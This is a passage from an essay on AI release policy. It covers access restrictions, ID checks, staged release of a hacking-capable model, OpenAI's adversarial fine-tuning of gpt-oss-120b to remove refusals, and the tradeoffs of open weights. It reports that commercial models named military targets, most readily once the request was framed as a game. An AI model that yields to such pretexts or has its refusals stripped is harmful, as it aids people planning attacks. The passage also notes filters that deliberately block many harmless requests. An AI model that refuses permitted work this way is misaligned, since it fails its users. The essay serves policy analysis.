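Developers can restrict access to their models without waiting for a law. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. Both rules work less well against dishonest customers, such as those who opened fraudulent accounts with Anthropic in violation of its rules.

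Identity checks make cheating harder. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some business customers to show a government ID before they can use certain advanced models through the interface, and one ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. If each of the 20,000 accounts in the reseller network that Anthropic found had needed its own ID, the network would have had to borrow, buy or forge 20,000 of them, which is possible but much harder than creating email addresses. The checks also reduce everyone else's privacy, and checks strict enough to satisfy the June 12 order would have required establishing every user's nationality.

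Staged release gives software defenders access to a model before attackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A company that patches its computers monthly would be exposed for weeks. So Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted users and released Fable to the public, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking abilities.

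Fable's filters block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attacks. These measures work together because a customer who keeps trying to get past the filters will show up in the logs.

### Testing open weights as an attacker would

A developer that publishes weights has to assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, as EdgeRunner's engineers did with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A safety test of the model as released therefore shows very little about what people could do with it after downloading the weights.

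Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers acted as a well-funded attacker and trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could. They trained away its refusals. They gave it tasks related to creating biological threats, let it browse the web, and rewarded good answers. They also had it practice breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems to improve its hacking abilities.

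The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

More developers should run this kind of test before they publish, though it has limits. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also chose the attacks, the measure and the threshold. Someone may invent a better training method next year, when it will be too late to withdraw the weights. The study also covered biology and hacking but not planning an operation or sorting intelligence reports, the uses that ChatBIT's and Aiwu's developers had in mind.

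Comparing each new model with the best one already available creates another problem. Suppose, for illustration, that every release adds 5% to the abilities anyone can download. Each looks like a marginal change, but ten in a row add up to much more:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

Developers could avoid this by setting a fixed limit as well. OpenAI's "High" level was meant to work that way.

### Closed models and targeting requests

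Closed models don't reliably refuse military requests either. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports on tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. About half of the commercial models identified military targets as soon as the testers asked. Almost all did so after the testers said the request was for a game.

Pretending that a request is part of a game is one of the simplest jailbreaks, and it needs neither NUDT's library of past successes nor a set of split-up pictures. A developer with strong safeguards against hacking may have put less work into guarding against this kind of request.

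This result contrasts with the EdgeRunner study, in which GPT 5.2 refused 95% of questions written by American veterans. The two studies used different questions and models, so the figures aren't comparable. But they suggest that refusals can hinder a soldier who asks a plain question while barely slowing a stranger who is willing to lie. This is an argument for vetted access, since the user's identity would be a better basis for deciding whether to answer than the wording of the request.

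A chatbot's ability to name targets does not show that it can run a bombing campaign. The targets it names may be wrong, and an army also needs current intelligence and weapons. The famous military sites in any country are on ordinary maps.

### The case for holding models back

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't recall them once they are out. If it waits six months and learns that the model was harmless, it has lost some money and goodwill. But it can do nothing about the copies if it learns only after publishing that the model can find flaws in power stations. The larger the possible harm, the more this irreversibility should count in the decision to publish.

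Restricting a model's release also helps even if it only delays a rival. If Chinese models are seven months behind, restricting an American model gives defenders up to seven months to find and fix the flaws that the model can detect. The delay matters much more for hacking than for most other abilities, because the fixes still protect systems after the rival catches up.

The PLA depends heavily on models it can download, so if the best freely available model were much worse, its systems would probably be worse too.

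### The case for openness

The same evidence can support publishing, though, because the PLA already has good models to download. An American release helps it only if the new model is better than what it has:

gain = max(0, new model − best model already available)

If a Chinese open model scores 80 on some military task, an American model that scores 75 adds nothing to the PLA's capability, while one that scores 90 adds 10 points. Restricting the weaker American model would hurt American and allied users without limiting the PLA. Real comparisons are less simple because a model that is worse on average may be better at one job, but capable Chinese models still reduce what American restrictions can achieve.

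Those models are popular well beyond China. Fudan's article counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama. Many derivatives are small experiments, so the count measures developers' interest rather than how much people use the models. A Just Security essay on technological power accepts that export controls still work well for chipmaking machines and some sensitive military technology, but argues that they can't decide who leads in AI when developers on every continent are adapting open models. Two writers in Lawfare similarly call it a fallacy that denying rivals the best models keeps the United States ahead. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in late June that limits on release could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models abroad.

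Open release has military benefits too. The US Army could build TRACLM only because others had published their models, and the TrojAI researchers needed weights to look for backdoors. On the evening of June 12, any foreign hospital or defense ministry that relied on Fable lost access without warning, while those running downloaded models were unaffected. After that, allies may prefer a somewhat weaker model that nobody can switch off, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

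The two arguments conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they mostly concern different models. The argument for delay is strongest for a model like Mythos, which can do things that no downloadable model can. It is weak for a model that, even after hostile fine-tuning, still trails Chinese models that are already free to download. The hard cases are new American models that would be only slightly better than the best Chinese one. For those, a seven-month lead is a reason to wait only if someone uses the time to fix things, as the companies with early access to Mythos were supposed to do.
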